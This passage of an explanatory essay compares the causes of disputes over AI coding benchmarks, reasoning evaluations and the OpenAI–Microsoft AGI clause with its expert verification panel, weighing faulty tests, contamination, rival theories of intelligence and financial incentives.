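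OpenAI and Microsoft changed the arrangement in October 2025. An independent panel of experts would have to verify any declaration of AGI by OpenAI, and OpenAI would keep sharing revenue with Microsoft until then. Microsoft's rights to OpenAI's models and products would last until 2032 and include models developed after AGI. The companies have renegotiated repeatedly, so the clause may no longer work this way.

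The panel addressed one problem in Aguilera Briones's audit, since OpenAI would no longer certify an event it stood to gain from. But experts who disagree about what intelligence is would still need a definition, because otherwise the verdict could depend on who was on the panel. If the definition were based on labour, they might still argue over how much supervision a system may have.

### Comparing the causes

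One way to compare the three disputes is to imagine removing each possible cause and ask how much disagreement would be left.

| | If every test were accurate and uncontaminated | If everyone accepted the same theory of intelligence |
|---|---|---|
| Coding ability | Little, mainly about whether working code is enough | Almost as much as before |
| Reasoning | Whether a method is enough without reliable execution | The impossible puzzles and the reasons for stopping early |
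| AGI | Most of it | Which work counts, and who gets paid |

For coding ability, the main causes were faulty tests and contamination. Money played some part, because building tests from existing projects was cheaper than writing new ones, but the faults could have arisen without dishonesty. OpenAI published the two audits, and its models competed on both benchmarks.

The reasoning dispute arose partly because impossible puzzles and doubts about long answers made the results look more damaging than they were. Correcting for these problems still left the two sides disagreeing about what reasoning includes. They may not need a full theory of intelligence to resolve this. They could use separate terms for finding a method and carrying it out without mistakes, and test both.

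Rival theories of intelligence matter most for AGI, because they lead researchers to measure different things. If everyone agreed that intelligence is efficient learning, the psychometric and skill-acquisition definitions might merge, but an economist could still care only about which jobs a system can do. Money is a separate cause of disagreement. If one party must keep paying another until AGI arrives, the two may want different verdicts on whether it has arrived, even if they share a theory of intelligence.
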